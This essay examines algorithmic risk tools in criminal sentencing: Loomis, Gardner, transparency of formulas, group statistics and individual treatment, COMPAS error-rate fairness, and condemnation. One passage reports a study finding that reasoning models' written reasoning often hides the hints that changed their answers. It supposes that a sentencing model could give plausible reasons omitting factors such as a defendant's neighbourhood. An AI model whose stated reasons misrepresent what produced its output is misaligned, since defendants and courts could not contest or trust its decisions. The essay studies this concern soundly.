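Loomis's lawyer relied on the US Supreme Court's *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). Gardner had killed his wife, and the jury advised a life sentence, but the judge sentenced him to death, relying partly on a presentence report. Neither side's lawyers had seen the confidential part of the report, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the sentence without reading that part. The US Supreme Court set the sentence aside. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Gardner's death sentence was based partly on information he had no opportunity "to deny or explain".

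Florida argued that informants would not speak without a promise of secrecy, that disclosure would cause delay and might disrupt rehabilitation, and that judges could be trusted with secret information. Stevens answered that confidential remarks might be no better than gossip. He also thought that a judge who evaluated them alone would not hear a defence lawyer's view of their relevance and significance.

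Only two other justices joined his opinion, and Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, limited his own reasoning to death sentences. But a Wisconsin appeal court had applied *Gardner* to other sentences in 1989, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to explain why Loomis's case was different. It said that the judge in *Gardner* had relied on information that the defendant had no chance to dispute, whereas Loomis had seen his scores and the list of answers.

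This distinction works well for a wrongly recorded conviction. If the 23-year-old's report listed the convictions that went into his score, he would find the burglary there, just as he would in a presentence report he was allowed to read. But a secret formula might give great weight to an arrest at the age of 14. The defendant could confirm that the arrest happened, but he couldn't argue that it counts for too much without knowing its weight. Stevens wanted lawyers to be able to discuss the significance of facts as well as their truth, and that part of his reasoning favours Loomis.

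The Wisconsin justices also pointed out that Judge Horne and Loomis had the same copy of the assessment. That was fairer than in *Gardner*, but only because Horne knew as little about the formula as Loomis did. The judge in *Gardner* could at least read the confidential pages and decide whether to believe them. David Thompson, a psychological expert for Loomis, testified that a court using COMPAS didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

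The state can reasonably argue that independent testing could make up for some of the secrecy around a risk tool. Courts accept readings from breath-testing machines that hardly anyone in the courtroom understands, because independent tests have shown that the machines work. A New York study had found the accuracy of COMPAS, one such tool, satisfactory, but Wisconsin had not finished its own study. The rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, so the tool never had to pass the reliability test that expert evidence must pass at a trial. Even a favourable study would measure only how well the tool performs overall, and wouldn't help a defendant show that his own score is wrong.

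Disclosure is also of little use without a remedy. In *Funchess v. State*, a Florida court learned that another judge had read a confidential report before sentencing a defendant to death. It cancelled the sentence and ordered a new hearing where the lawyers could "explain, contradict, and argue" about the material. Loomis also wanted a new hearing, but without the score.

### Could the judge have ignored the score?

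When Loomis challenged his sentence, Judge Horne said that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and that he had used the scores only to corroborate what he already thought. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Horne may well have been right, but he had read the score before he chose the sentence, so neither he nor anyone else could check what he would have done without it.

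It is also hard to tell how independent Horne's other reasons were of the score. He cited Loomis's criminal history and failures under supervision. The COMPAS list included the 12 arrests, the returns to custody from parole and four new charges or arrests while on probation. When the score reinforced Horne's view of that history, some of the same facts counted twice. The seriousness of the crime was more clearly a separate reason.

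An appeal court would struggle to detect the score's influence. A judge might give a man six years after seeing his score when she would otherwise have given him five, and sincerely explain the sentence by his record and his crime. Those reasons support six years about as well as five, so the transcript could be identical to one from a judge who had ignored the score.

In Loomis's own case, appeal judges disagreed about whether Horne had relied on the risk assessment. The Court of Appeals thought he had, according to *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015), which Loomis's lawyer wrote. The Supreme Court concluded he had given it little or no weight. If appeal judges can't agree on how a sentencing judge used a score, Roggensack's distinction between considering it and relying on it gives a defendant little protection. A judge could make her claim not to have relied on the score easier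 to check by writing down a provisional sentence before she opened the risk assessment, but the ruling doesn't require this.

A defender of the ruling could say that none of this matters because appeal courts mostly ask whether good enough reasons support a sentence, not what the judge was actually thinking. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. The rule is enough if the state owes a defendant only adequate reasons, but not if it owes him a true account of why he got his sentence.

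### Causes and justifications

A cause of a decision is something that made it come out as it did, while a justification is a consideration that counts in its favour. The same fact can be both, as when a judge adds a year because the victim was a child. But when a judge in Louisiana gives a longer sentence because the local football team lost, the defeat is a cause of the sentence and not a justification for it.

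A list of weighted factors shows a defendant what caused his score. Wisconsin's corrections department warns its staff that someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and failures under supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. If he had the exact weights, he could calculate the score himself, but he still would not know why being unemployed should help to put him in prison. The weights may be right for forecasting, but that does not show whether it is fair to punish him based on them.

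Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that opening an algorithm's inner workings to scrutiny isn't the best way to make its decisions fair or contestable. Ryberg complains in *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* that people often object to opaque sentencing algorithms without working out why opacity is a problem. Part of the answer is that a defendant needs to know both what caused a decision and what is supposed to justify it, for different purposes. If the weights show that his postcode raises his score, his lawyer can ask whether it is standing in for race. If the judge says that he deserves more because he planned the crime, his lawyer can argue that he didn't plan it, or that a plan made in ten minutes shouldn't count for much.

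### Judges are opaque too

Vincent Chiao and other philosophers reply that nobody can inspect a judge's mind either. A judge may reach her decision by instinct and compose the reasons afterwards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022) reports a similar explanation from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and his colleagues, who think people demand less openness from human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

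Spamann and Klöhn's experiment is good evidence for this reply, because the judges' written reasons would have misled anyone trying to learn what had influenced their decisions.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. This inference is doubtful, because judges might be too opaque as well. Similarly, if two hospitals are equally dirty, patients can complain about both. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further and argues that some situations call for a higher standard of transparency from algorithms than from people.

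The comparison still matters to a state choosing between a judge and a machine. If the reasons judges give are not the true causes of their decisions, a defendant who gets only a number instead loses very little. Anyone who favors human judges therefore has to explain what those reasons are good for even then.

### What stated reasons do

A judge's stated reason gives the defendant something to challenge, even if it isn't her real reason. Suppose a judge gives a robber four years because she dislikes his manner, but writes that the sentence reflects a week of planning. If phone records show that he joined the others an hour before the robbery, her stated reason fails, and an appeal court can send the case back without finding out what she really thought. In Wisconsin, an appeal court can overturn a sentence if the judge did not explain her reasoning, got the facts wrong or relied on clearly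 irrelevant or improper factors.

Loomis was able to challenge another of Horne's reasons. Horne said he was sentencing Loomis on the basis that Loomis had at least been in the car during the shooting. The defence replied that the DNA on the gun wasn't Loomis's and that police had found a cartridge on the passenger seat, which suggested that the gunman had been driving alone. Horne found the prosecution's account more convincing, and the justices let that stand. Loomis lost the argument, but he knew what he had to disprove and could offer evidence against it, which he could not do with the weights inside COMPAS.

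Written reasons also constrain the judge's later decisions. If she gives one robber four years because he planned the crime for a week, the lawyer for a later robber who acted on impulse can quote her. She must then give that robber a shorter sentence or find a difference between the cases that she is willing to state in public. Having to write down a reason may also change her mind about a sentence, because for some sentences she can find no reason she is willing to make public.

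People can also criticise the reasons a judge gives. In a 2010 Wisconsin case, the defendant, Harris, complained that the judge had held it against him that he stayed at home while his child's mother worked. The state's Supreme Court concluded from the judge's remarks that he had criticised Harris for being an irresponsible father, and that Harris's sex had nothing to do with it. Readers may think the court was generous to the judge, but they can read his remarks and decide for themselves.

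A judge's stated reasons do not show that the judge is unbiased. If the law allows between two and six years, an able judge can find respectable reasons for nearly any sentence in that range, and a judge who is harsher on black defendants will not include that in the written reasons. Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss the concern that plausible but false explanations could make a discriminatory system look legitimate. The best way to find such a bias is to compare hundreds of sentences, whether a person or a machine chose them.

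### A simple rule that anyone can read

If the court publishes the points rule that misclassified the 23-year-old and tells each defendant what counted toward their score, the rule easily meets part of the condition. He can see, without an expert or guesses about what the judge was thinking, that removing the burglary takes him from five points to three. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine* points out that it is easy to see which factors a simple if/then rule uses, and much harder with more elaborate code.

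Courts may lose little accuracy by using published formulas, since very short ones have matched COMPAS. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts should use models simple enough to interpret directly. She says these can forecast reoffending as well as opaque models, though they may cost more to develop. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* proposes open-source sentencing tools, with public code, weights and anonymised training data. It predicts that governments would pay more at the start, because they would in effect be buying the algorithm outright. The extra expense is worth it, because publication would remove an objection that reached a state supreme court.

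But the defendant can use a published rule only to show that the court has applied it wrongly. Suppose both convictions are his, and he committed both offences at 17 while living with a violent stepfather. The rule still gives him five points. It fully explains that score, but the sentence still needs to be justified. He can write to a legislator about the weights, but he can't get a lower sentence unless somebody has the power to hear why the rule fits him badly and reduce it.

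### A language model that writes reasons

A language model can produce something much closer to a judgment. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses one to sort cases by legal merit and give reasons for each. They also report a Dutch pilot in which a model helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases.

When a judge decides first and has a model write the reasons, those reasons are always written after the decision, and by something that did not make it. The judge also misses the chance to discover, by trying to write down a reason, that she has none. When the model both decides and explains, its explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually produced the output. A merely plausible explanation gives reasons that could have produced the output.

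In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases in which a hint changed the answer. In those cases, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Later models may do better, and results from multiple-choice questions may not apply to sentencing. Still, a defendant's name or neighbourhood could affect the sentence a model recommends, while its written reasons give a sound account of his record and mention neither.

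Methods that explain a model from the outside have weaknesses. One common method, LIME, changes the input slightly, measures how the output changes and builds a simple model of which factors mattered in that case and very similar ones. This explanation may not hold for other cases, and several contradictory explanations can fit the same opaque system.

How much this matters depends on what the reasons are for. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that unfaithful explanations are a poor way to find errors, because a defendant may attack a factor that barely affected the output. But if reasons are valued because they let him take part as a rational person, plausible ones may be enough, since those are all he gets from a judge. Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards judging explanations by whether ordinary people can use them to challenge a decision effectively.

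The defence of judges' reasons also applies partly to models. An appeal court can overturn a sentence imposed by a model because a stated reason is false or unlawful, and critics can publicly criticise the model's reasoning. Holding the model to its earlier reasoning would take more work, because the state would have to keep its past rulings, require later rulings to follow them or explain the difference, and apply the same rule to any replacement model. The state would also need someone other than the model to hear appeals, since otherwise the reasoning a defendant disputed might also decide the appeal.

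In one respect, a model would be easier to challenge than a judge. Judge Horne could not forget Loomis's COMPAS score and sentence him again, but a court could delete the score, or the burglary that someone else committed, from a model's input and run the case a hundred times with the entry and a hundred times without it. If the average sentence were eight months shorter without the entry, the defendant would have evidence of how much it had added to his sentence, whatever reasons the model had written. He would need access to the same version of the model and a court willing to act on the result.

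## Being treated as an individual and as an equal

A defendant who has had a hearing, corrected his record and seen the formula can still object to his risk score. Suppose a well-calibrated tool gives him a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, and the judge adds a year to his sentence because of it. That figure comes from how often other men with similar files reoffended after leaving prison. He hasn't committed the predicted crime, so he can say that he is serving the extra year because of what they did. Eric Loomis made a similar complaint in Wisconsin. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, argues that risk tools change the subject of criminal law from an autonomous individual to "merely a predicted object".

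The problem can arise without software. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen (2021) describes the case of Charles Shonubi, whom an American court convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. The court based his sentence on eight times the amount he was carrying when he was caught. He appealed, and the appeal court sent the case back. The prosecution then estimated the total from the amounts seized from other smugglers at the same airport. The appeal court sent the case back again, because such figures "relate to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically".

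### Facts the tool leaves out

Some people who make this complaint mean that the tool uses too little information about the person. Louisiana's TIGER, for example, seems to ignore anything a prisoner has done in prison to change. That is a good objection to TIGER, but its builders could answer it by adding inputs. Jorgensen cites Bernard Harcourt, a critic of actuarial punishment, for the point that statistical methods can fit a sentence to a person more closely than broad sentencing categories do.

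A more detailed score can also be less fair. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) lists financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence and the crimes of friends or family among the facts that can raise a risk score. A tool that includes parental neglect uses more information about a man than one that includes only his age, but few people would say that it treats him more justly when it raises his score because his parents neglected him.

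### What a group rate says about one person

Jeff Ewert, a Canadian prisoner who challenged risk tools in court, argues in *Cookie-Cutter Corrections* that inferring an individual's risk from group data is a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a group is true of each member.

If most men like a particular offender reoffend, that is evidence that he will too, but it does not prove it. If 60 in 100 men with his record reoffend, and nobody knows anything else that distinguishes them, it is reasonable to be 60 per cent confident that he will.

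That confidence depends on what the forecaster knows. The simple tool gives a 25-year-old with four arrests a 39 per cent chance of reoffending. Suppose that 64 per cent of such men have jobs, and that 30 per cent of those with jobs reoffend, compared with 55 per cent of those without. A second tool that also uses employment would give an employed man a 30 per cent chance. Both tools are calibrated, so neither number is a mistake, and a third tool might give him a different one. Jorgensen argues that it is reckless to harm someone because of a belief that could be overturned by a little more information, and that a belief based on statistics alone always could be. This is a good reason to look for more information before jailing someone, but a judge's impression of a defendant may be just as easy to overturn.

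Evidence that seems to be about one person also depends on rates. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, imagines that a ride-sharing car has injured a pedestrian. In one version, a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says the car was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80 per cent of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. Most people would hold Uber liable only in the first version, although the probability is the same in both. The witness's reliability is a statistic too, so the use of statistics can't explain why people treat the two versions differently.

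Geddes tries to explain the difference by how much control people have over what happens to them. Suppose 99 per cent of a concert audience got in without paying, and a court convicts you because of that figure, although you bought a ticket. Buying it did not protect you, and you are being punished for what the others did. The next audience will also have less reason to buy tickets.

### Punishment for what a person did

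Unlike the honest concertgoer, an offender awaiting sentence has committed a crime, so his complaint is about the extra time he gets because of a prediction. If two men with the same record commit the same burglary, and the younger gets six more months because younger men reoffend more, those six months depend on his age, which he can't change, and on what other young men have done.

Jorgensen tries to say exactly what right this violates. One candidate is a right to be treated as law-abiding until your own conduct shows otherwise, an idea she takes from the philosopher R. A. Duff. That would protect people before trial, but a convicted burglar has already lost the presumption. She proposes instead that everyone has a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of criminal law. Wrongdoing by some people doesn't weaken anyone else's claim against bearing extra costs, even if they belong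 to the same group. On this view, the state may use a fact to predict crime only under three conditions:

- **Control:** people must be able to change the fact by their own choices, in practice as well as in principle.
- **Transparency:** people must know that the state uses it, so that they can avoid it or campaign against it.
- **Burdens:** any extra cost that people can't avoid must bring a greater benefit to the same people who bear it.

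These conditions exclude age, sex and race. They also exclude income, education, neighbourhood and friends' arrest records, because using those would add to disadvantages people didn't choose. Officials might want to keep the remaining factors secret so that criminals can't manipulate their scores. Jorgensen replies that this matters only when people can easily change a factor without changing their behaviour. If the factor is buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which can be used in bombs, anyone who stops buying it to lower his score also becomes less able to build one.

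Jorgensen's position would rule out most forecasts of street crime. The simple tool uses age and arrests, but she would exclude age and treat earlier contact with the police as a sign of disadvantage. She accepts that what remains may predict too poorly to justify using it. She has doubts even about using low scores only for leniency, because the benefits would go mainly to people without signs of disadvantage, and the public might lose interest in those who didn't benefit. She is more hopeful about forecasting fraud and wage theft, where suspects tend to be well off and each offence has many victims.

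Tashmia Sabera (2025), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, thinks Jorgensen has reduced a claim about respect to one about fair shares. She follows the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, for whom treating a man as an individual means treating his past choices as his own and recognising that he can still choose differently. A man with violent impulses, for instance, can reflect on and control them. Sabera argues that the theory of punishment that best fits this account is negative retributivism, which allows the state to punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve. Predictive punishment, or extra punishment because of a forecast, is then wrong however accurate the forecast is, since nobody deserves punishment for a crime he hasn't committed.

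Sabera also doubts that the control condition works. The COMPAS questionnaire covers how often a defendant feels discouraged and what his friends are like. A man who grew up among poverty and crime is more likely to have friends with criminal records, so he may have less control over these things than it seems. She would allow algorithms to help find the causes of crime and guide long-term policy, but not to decide anyone's punishment.

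Sabera accepts a difficult implication of her view, that a convicted person should not be locked up because of a forecast alone, even if the feared crime is inciting genocide. She allows preventive detention in rare cases where someone's own actions show that he poses a grave danger, and she says that posing such a danger can be a form of desert. This exception weakens her case, because if being dangerous can make someone deserve detention, an accurate forecast of danger seems relevant to what he deserves.

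Her argument is strongest against sentences longer than the crime deserves. If a robbery deserves between two and four years, and a low score shortens a robber's sentence from three years to two and a half, he still serves no more than he deserves. But an equally guilty robber with a high score would serve longer, which is wrong on a strict view of proportionality. Similarly, a parole board that refuses to release a prisoner before his deserved sentence ends does not punish him more than he deserves, but he may serve longer than an equally guilty prisoner who is released.

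Neither philosopher's argument requires a human decision-maker. Jorgensen says the right she defends also limits decisions that involve no prediction, such as cash bail, which leaves poor defendants in jail while richer ones pay and go home. A judge who adds a year because "boys from that street always come back" has punished the defendant for his neighbours' crimes without using an algorithm.

### Woodson and Ewert

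The best-known legal statement of the ideal of individual treatment comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). North Carolina had made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, James Woodson waited in the car as a lookout while two other men went in to rob a shop and one of them shot someone dead. The Court struck down the law, which prescribed the same sentence for the lookout as for the gunman. The lead opinion, by three justices, required courts to consider the individual offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence before imposing death.

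*Woodson* is a death penalty case, and the Court has not applied its rule to prison sentences generally. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), it upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine. Moreover, human judges imposed the sentence in *Woodson* under a law that human legislators wrote. That law was at fault because it excluded everything about Woodson except his conviction. A fixed points system would have the same fault, but a machine that could consider whatever a defendant raised might not have it.

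Ewert's case concerned a different failure, which was judging someone from one population by figures from another. Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murdering one woman and attacking another in 1984. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, because researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges found that the Service had broken its statutory duty to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The Service had known of the concern since 2000 but had done no research on these five tools, and it had used scores from some of them in decisions about Ewert's security level, temporary absences and parole recommendations.

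Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about Indigenous prisoners. His own expert could not say whether any cultural bias was slight or profound, and his constitutional claims failed because no evidence showed that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The majority noted that the tools might equally understate it. The two dissenting judges thought the duty covered only accurate record-keeping, such as writing down the right test score.

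A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada told prison officials to stop assuming that identical treatment is always fair. It required research into whether their assessment tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, and officials could keep using the tools if they passed. The government had argued that the tools protect prisoners from clinicians' subjective bias. A psychologist without a tool may also judge an Indigenous man by experience gained mostly with non-Indigenous people, and that experience is harder to test than a questionnaire.

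### Judges generalise too

A parole board member who trusts a man because he kept going to classes is relying on a belief about men who keep going to classes. Without such beliefs, the board could not infer anything about a prisoner's future from his past.

Manchanda and colleagues show how far magistrates' decisions can follow general rules. For each of the 21 magistrates in Houston's county, they built small decision trees, with up to five questions in a row about facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations. After the researchers set aside the cases that fitted no simple rule, the trees matched at least 85 per cent of the decisions of 17 magistrates. But the magistrates followed different rules. The researchers estimate that two of them would disagree about 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or younger. A young man's freedom could therefore depend on which magistrate heard his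 case and what that magistrate believed about young men. He cannot read those beliefs as he could a published formula, and nobody may ever have checked them against what young men did after release.

### The unusual fact

A person can still notice a relevant fact that the algorithm's inputs don't record. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book favoured formulas over clinicians, gave the standard example. A formula may give a high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Calvin Alexander's blindness may be a fact of this kind. Such facts are rare in old files, so there is little data for software to use in estimating how much they matter, but a board member can see at once that a nearly blind man is less likely to burgle houses.

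However, officials also see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a tool puts 200 prisoners in a band with a predicted reoffending rate of 60 per cent, and the board decides that all 200 are exceptions who will not reoffend. Twenty of them really are exceptions, each with a 10 per cent chance of reoffending. The other 180 are typical of the band.

| | Board right | Tool right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real exceptions | 18 | 2 |
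| 180 mistaken exceptions | 72 | 108 |
| Total | 90 | 110 |

The board was right about every real exception but still made 20 more wrong forecasts than the tool. On average, each real exception gains 0.8 of a correct forecast and each mistaken one loses 0.2, so the board breaks even at four mistaken exceptions for each real one. In a band where 90 per cent reoffend, a mistaken exception loses as much as a real one gains, so at least half the board's exceptions would have to be real for it to break even. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

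An exception is easier to trust when it rests on a fact anyone could check, such as another man's conviction in the prisoner's file or the prisoner now being paralysed, than when it rests on an official's impression that he seemed sincere. Manchanda and colleagues traced a sample of the Houston magistrates' unexplained decisions to errors and gaps in the data, and concluded that courts will always need people to deal with such cases. However, they had no evidence on whether the magistrates' departures predicted conduct better than a formula would have. A language model that read the whole file might also notice the paralysis. Unusual facts are therefore a good reason to let someone or something look beyond the fixed inputs, but a weaker reason to insist on a human.

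### Mercy

A parole board may depart from a forecast out of mercy, even if it doesn't think the forecast is wrong. Mercy means punishing someone less than justice would permit, out of concern for him or for people who depend on him. Ray Soileau's sick mother asked the Louisiana board to send him home to look after her. Her illness did not make his crime less serious, and the members could have voted to release him without believing that it made him safer. They may have thought that her need was a reason to be merciful.

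In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) refers to his earlier work defending a strong role in adjudication for mercy and for equity, the correction of a rule where it fits a case badly. He also notes that Kantians and utilitarians have long been sceptical about mercy. The sceptics reasonably worry that a prisoner with an articulate mother may get mercy when an equally deserving prisoner with no family does not, and that judges may show mercy mostly to people they find likeable.

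Evidence that exceptions lower accuracy doesn't count against mercy in the same way, because a merciful official may not be making a prediction. She may know that the man is still a moderate risk and release him anyway. The public then bears that risk, so she has to weigh it in her decision.

A legislature could require software to take a year off the sentence of anyone whose parent needs care. This would help many families, but prisoners could claim the year as a right, so it would be a rule about sentence length rather than mercy. A language model with a general instruction to be merciful would have more discretion. It might choose the same cases as a kind judge, but on many accounts of mercy, only someone entitled to insist on a punishment can show mercy by waiving it.

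### Equal scores, unequal errors

Even a tool that treats every file alike can make most of its mistakes about one group. Suppose a tool sorts people into a high and a low band, and it is calibrated for two groups. In both groups, 60 per cent of the high band and 10 per cent of the low band reoffend. The base rate is 40 per cent in Group A and 20 per cent in Group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the bands have to look like this:

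| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 600 | 200 |
| – of whom reoffend | 360 | 120 |
| – of whom do not | 240 | 80 |
| Low band | 400 | 800 |
| – of whom reoffend | 40 | 80 |
| – of whom do not | 360 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 240 of 600 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| Reoffenders missed | 40 of 400 = 10% | 80 of 200 = 40% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend whom the tool puts in the high band. This rate is four times as high for Group A as for Group B. The tool is more often too lenient with Group B, leaving a larger share of the people who would reoffend out of the high band. Group membership is not an input to the tool, and "high" means the same thing for everyone.

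The result follows from an identity:

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p × c

Here *b* is the base rate, *p* is the share of people in the high band who reoffend, and *c* is the share of reoffenders who were placed in the high band. The false positive rate is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 40 per cent, for Group A and 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 10 per cent, for Group B. If *p* is the same for both groups but *b* is not, the false positive rates can match only if *c* differs, so that the tool misses a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other.

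### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the dispute as one between people who measure fairness by false positive rates and people who use calibration instead or in addition. Both sides could be right, because they had calculated different things from the same records.

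Mathematicians and computer scientists soon explained why. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity above and applied it to COMPAS. The same year Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a more general proof for scores with any number of levels. They showed that a tool can't meet three conditions at once unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly: it is calibrated within each group, it gives both groups' reoffenders the same average score, and it gives both groups' non-reoffenders the same average score.

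The proofs don't establish which kind of fairness matters more. There is a strong case for calibration, because without it a judge who treats two people with the same score alike is treating different risks alike. Its defenders can add that nobody in Group A does worse than someone in Group B with the same file. But a man in Group A who would never have reoffended can reply that men like him are much more likely to be placed in the high band than men in Group B who wouldn't have reoffended either, and that he bears this burden because others in his group offend more. Jorgensen's burdens condition supports his objection, especially if poverty or heavy policing explains why Group A's files look worse.

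### What equal error rates would cost

The state could equalise the false positive rates in the example by moving three-quarters of Group A's high band into the low band at random. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 10 per cent. But Group A's low band would then contain 310 reoffenders instead of 40, and 36 per cent of its members would reoffend, compared with 10 per cent of Group B's low band. A board that released everyone in the low band would release 270 more people who went on to reoffend. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that meeting the common definitions of fairness must in theory reduce public safety to some extent. A better method than random reclassification would make the reduction smaller in this example, but would not eliminate it.

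Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this. They estimate that the COMPAS records contain racial bias and that prediction models like COMPAS make it worse. They also argue that adding fairness constraints need not reduce accuracy about what matters, and can improve the prediction of violent crime. Their main reason is that the usual measure of accuracy counts rearrests. Two groups that offend equally often could have the base rates of 40 and 20 per cent if the police caught Group A's offenders twice as often. The calibrated tool would then be wrong about crime, and bringing the groups' scores closer together would make it more accurate.

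This is a good objection to treating a loss of accuracy about arrests as a loss of public safety, but the proofs still apply whenever the true rates differ. Without reliable data on who commits crimes, it is also hard to show how much of the gap in arrests comes from policing, and so how much to correct for it. Requiring equal error rates probably reduces public safety less than the arrest figures suggest, but nobody knows by how much.

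### The same errors without the tool

Replacing the tool with a person doesn't remove the problem, because the identity holds for any yes-or-no forecast, whoever makes it. Dressel and Farid's online volunteers made errors much like those of COMPAS. Jorgensen reports the rates for their pooled answers:

| | False positives, black defendants | False positives, white defendants | Misses, black defendants | Misses, white defendants |
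|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 40.4% | 25.4% | 30.9% | 47.9% |
| Volunteers not told race | 37.1% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.3% |
| Volunteers told race | 40.0% | 26.2% | 30.0% | 42.1% |

The gaps were somewhat smaller for the volunteers than for COMPAS but still large, even when the volunteers did not know anyone's race. Judges might do better or worse. Manchanda and colleagues note that Kleinberg's bail study in New York found that a model could have reduced both jailing and racial disparities compared with the judges' decisions.

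Putting a judge in charge of a tool may add her errors to the tool's. Jorgensen considers a case where judges are told that a high score is enough for a harsh decision but not necessary. A biased judge could then be harsh to a black defendant with a low score, while the tool's false positives would still count against other black defendants.

Unequal error rates are a reason not to decide who goes to prison on accuracy alone, but not a reason to prefer a human decision-maker. A black defendant who would never have reoffended has the same complaint against a judge as against an algorithm if the mistakes fall mostly on people like him. The complaint against the judge would be harder to prove, because judges seldom record the forecasts they act on.

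## Condemnation and responsibility for punishment

When a court sentences a burglar to prison, the state confines him and publicly tells him that he did wrong. Several philosophers think this condemnation requires a person, however well a machine could choose the prison term.

### Punishments and penalties

A motorist who overstays at a parking meter and a shop assistant who steals from the till may each have to pay £50, but only the assistant has a criminal conviction, and only she is likely to feel ashamed. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the distinction between penalties and punishments famous in a 1965 article, *The Expressive Function of Punishment*. Parking tickets are among his examples of mere penalties, as are demotions and failing grades, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*. For Feinberg, a punishment also expresses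 resentment and disapproval, either from the official who imposes it or from the people in whose name the official acts.

Punishment differs from other forms of confinement because it expresses public condemnation, not because it is more severe. Quarantine can confine someone for weeks without suggesting any fault, but a thief who spends one day in jail has been publicly condemned. In prison, the confinement itself normally expresses the disapproval. *Punishment as Language* quotes Feinberg's remark about a prisoner that "the very walls of his cell condemn him".

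Feinberg thought condemnation was valuable apart from any effect on crime. By punishing an offender, a state disowns an act it might otherwise seem to approve of. His example was a Texas law, since repealed, under which it was no crime for a husband to kill a man he caught committing adultery with his wife. Feinberg thought the law expressed an appalling attitude on behalf of everyone in Texas.

The state also expresses condemnation through the length of a sentence. In 2016 a California jury convicted Brock Turner, a student swimmer at Stanford University, of sexually assaulting an unconscious woman. Prosecutors asked for six years in prison, and Judge Aaron Persky gave him six months in jail. People thought the judge had treated a grave crime as a minor one, and much of their anger had little to do with whether Turner would reoffend.

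### Punishment as communication

R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, thinks punishment should communicate with the offender as well as express disapproval. Communication requires someone who can understand and reply, whereas people can express disapproval even of a dead man. For Duff, a trial calls a defendant to answer a charge, and punishment continues the exchange as a kind of secular penance. It should press the offender to face what he did and repent, and by undergoing it he can apologise to the victim and his fellow citizens. In punishing him this way, the state addresses him as a responsible member of the community.

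Duff's account fits a common view of crime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), a crime is a public wrong, meaning the offender must answer for it to the whole political community as well as to the victim.

Liberals object to Duff's view because they think a person's conscience is none of the state's business. Many offenders will never repent, and critics who prefer Feinberg's version say the public can have good reason to condemn an offender who isn't listening. Duff can reply that the state only tries to persuade the offender, and that even a failed attempt treats him as someone who could have listened.

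Feinberg's account requires somebody to disapprove of the crime, and Duff's also requires somebody for the offender to answer to. Turner owed an apology to the woman he assaulted, and perhaps to other Californians, but it is hard to see how he could owe one to a sentencing program.

### Why software might be unable to condemn

The argument against letting software choose sentences runs as follows.

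1. A prison sentence condemns the offender as well as confining him.
2. To condemn someone, an agent must be able to judge that he did wrong and must have the standing to tell him so.
3. Software has no such standing.
4. So if software alone chooses the sentence, the state confines the offender without condemning him.

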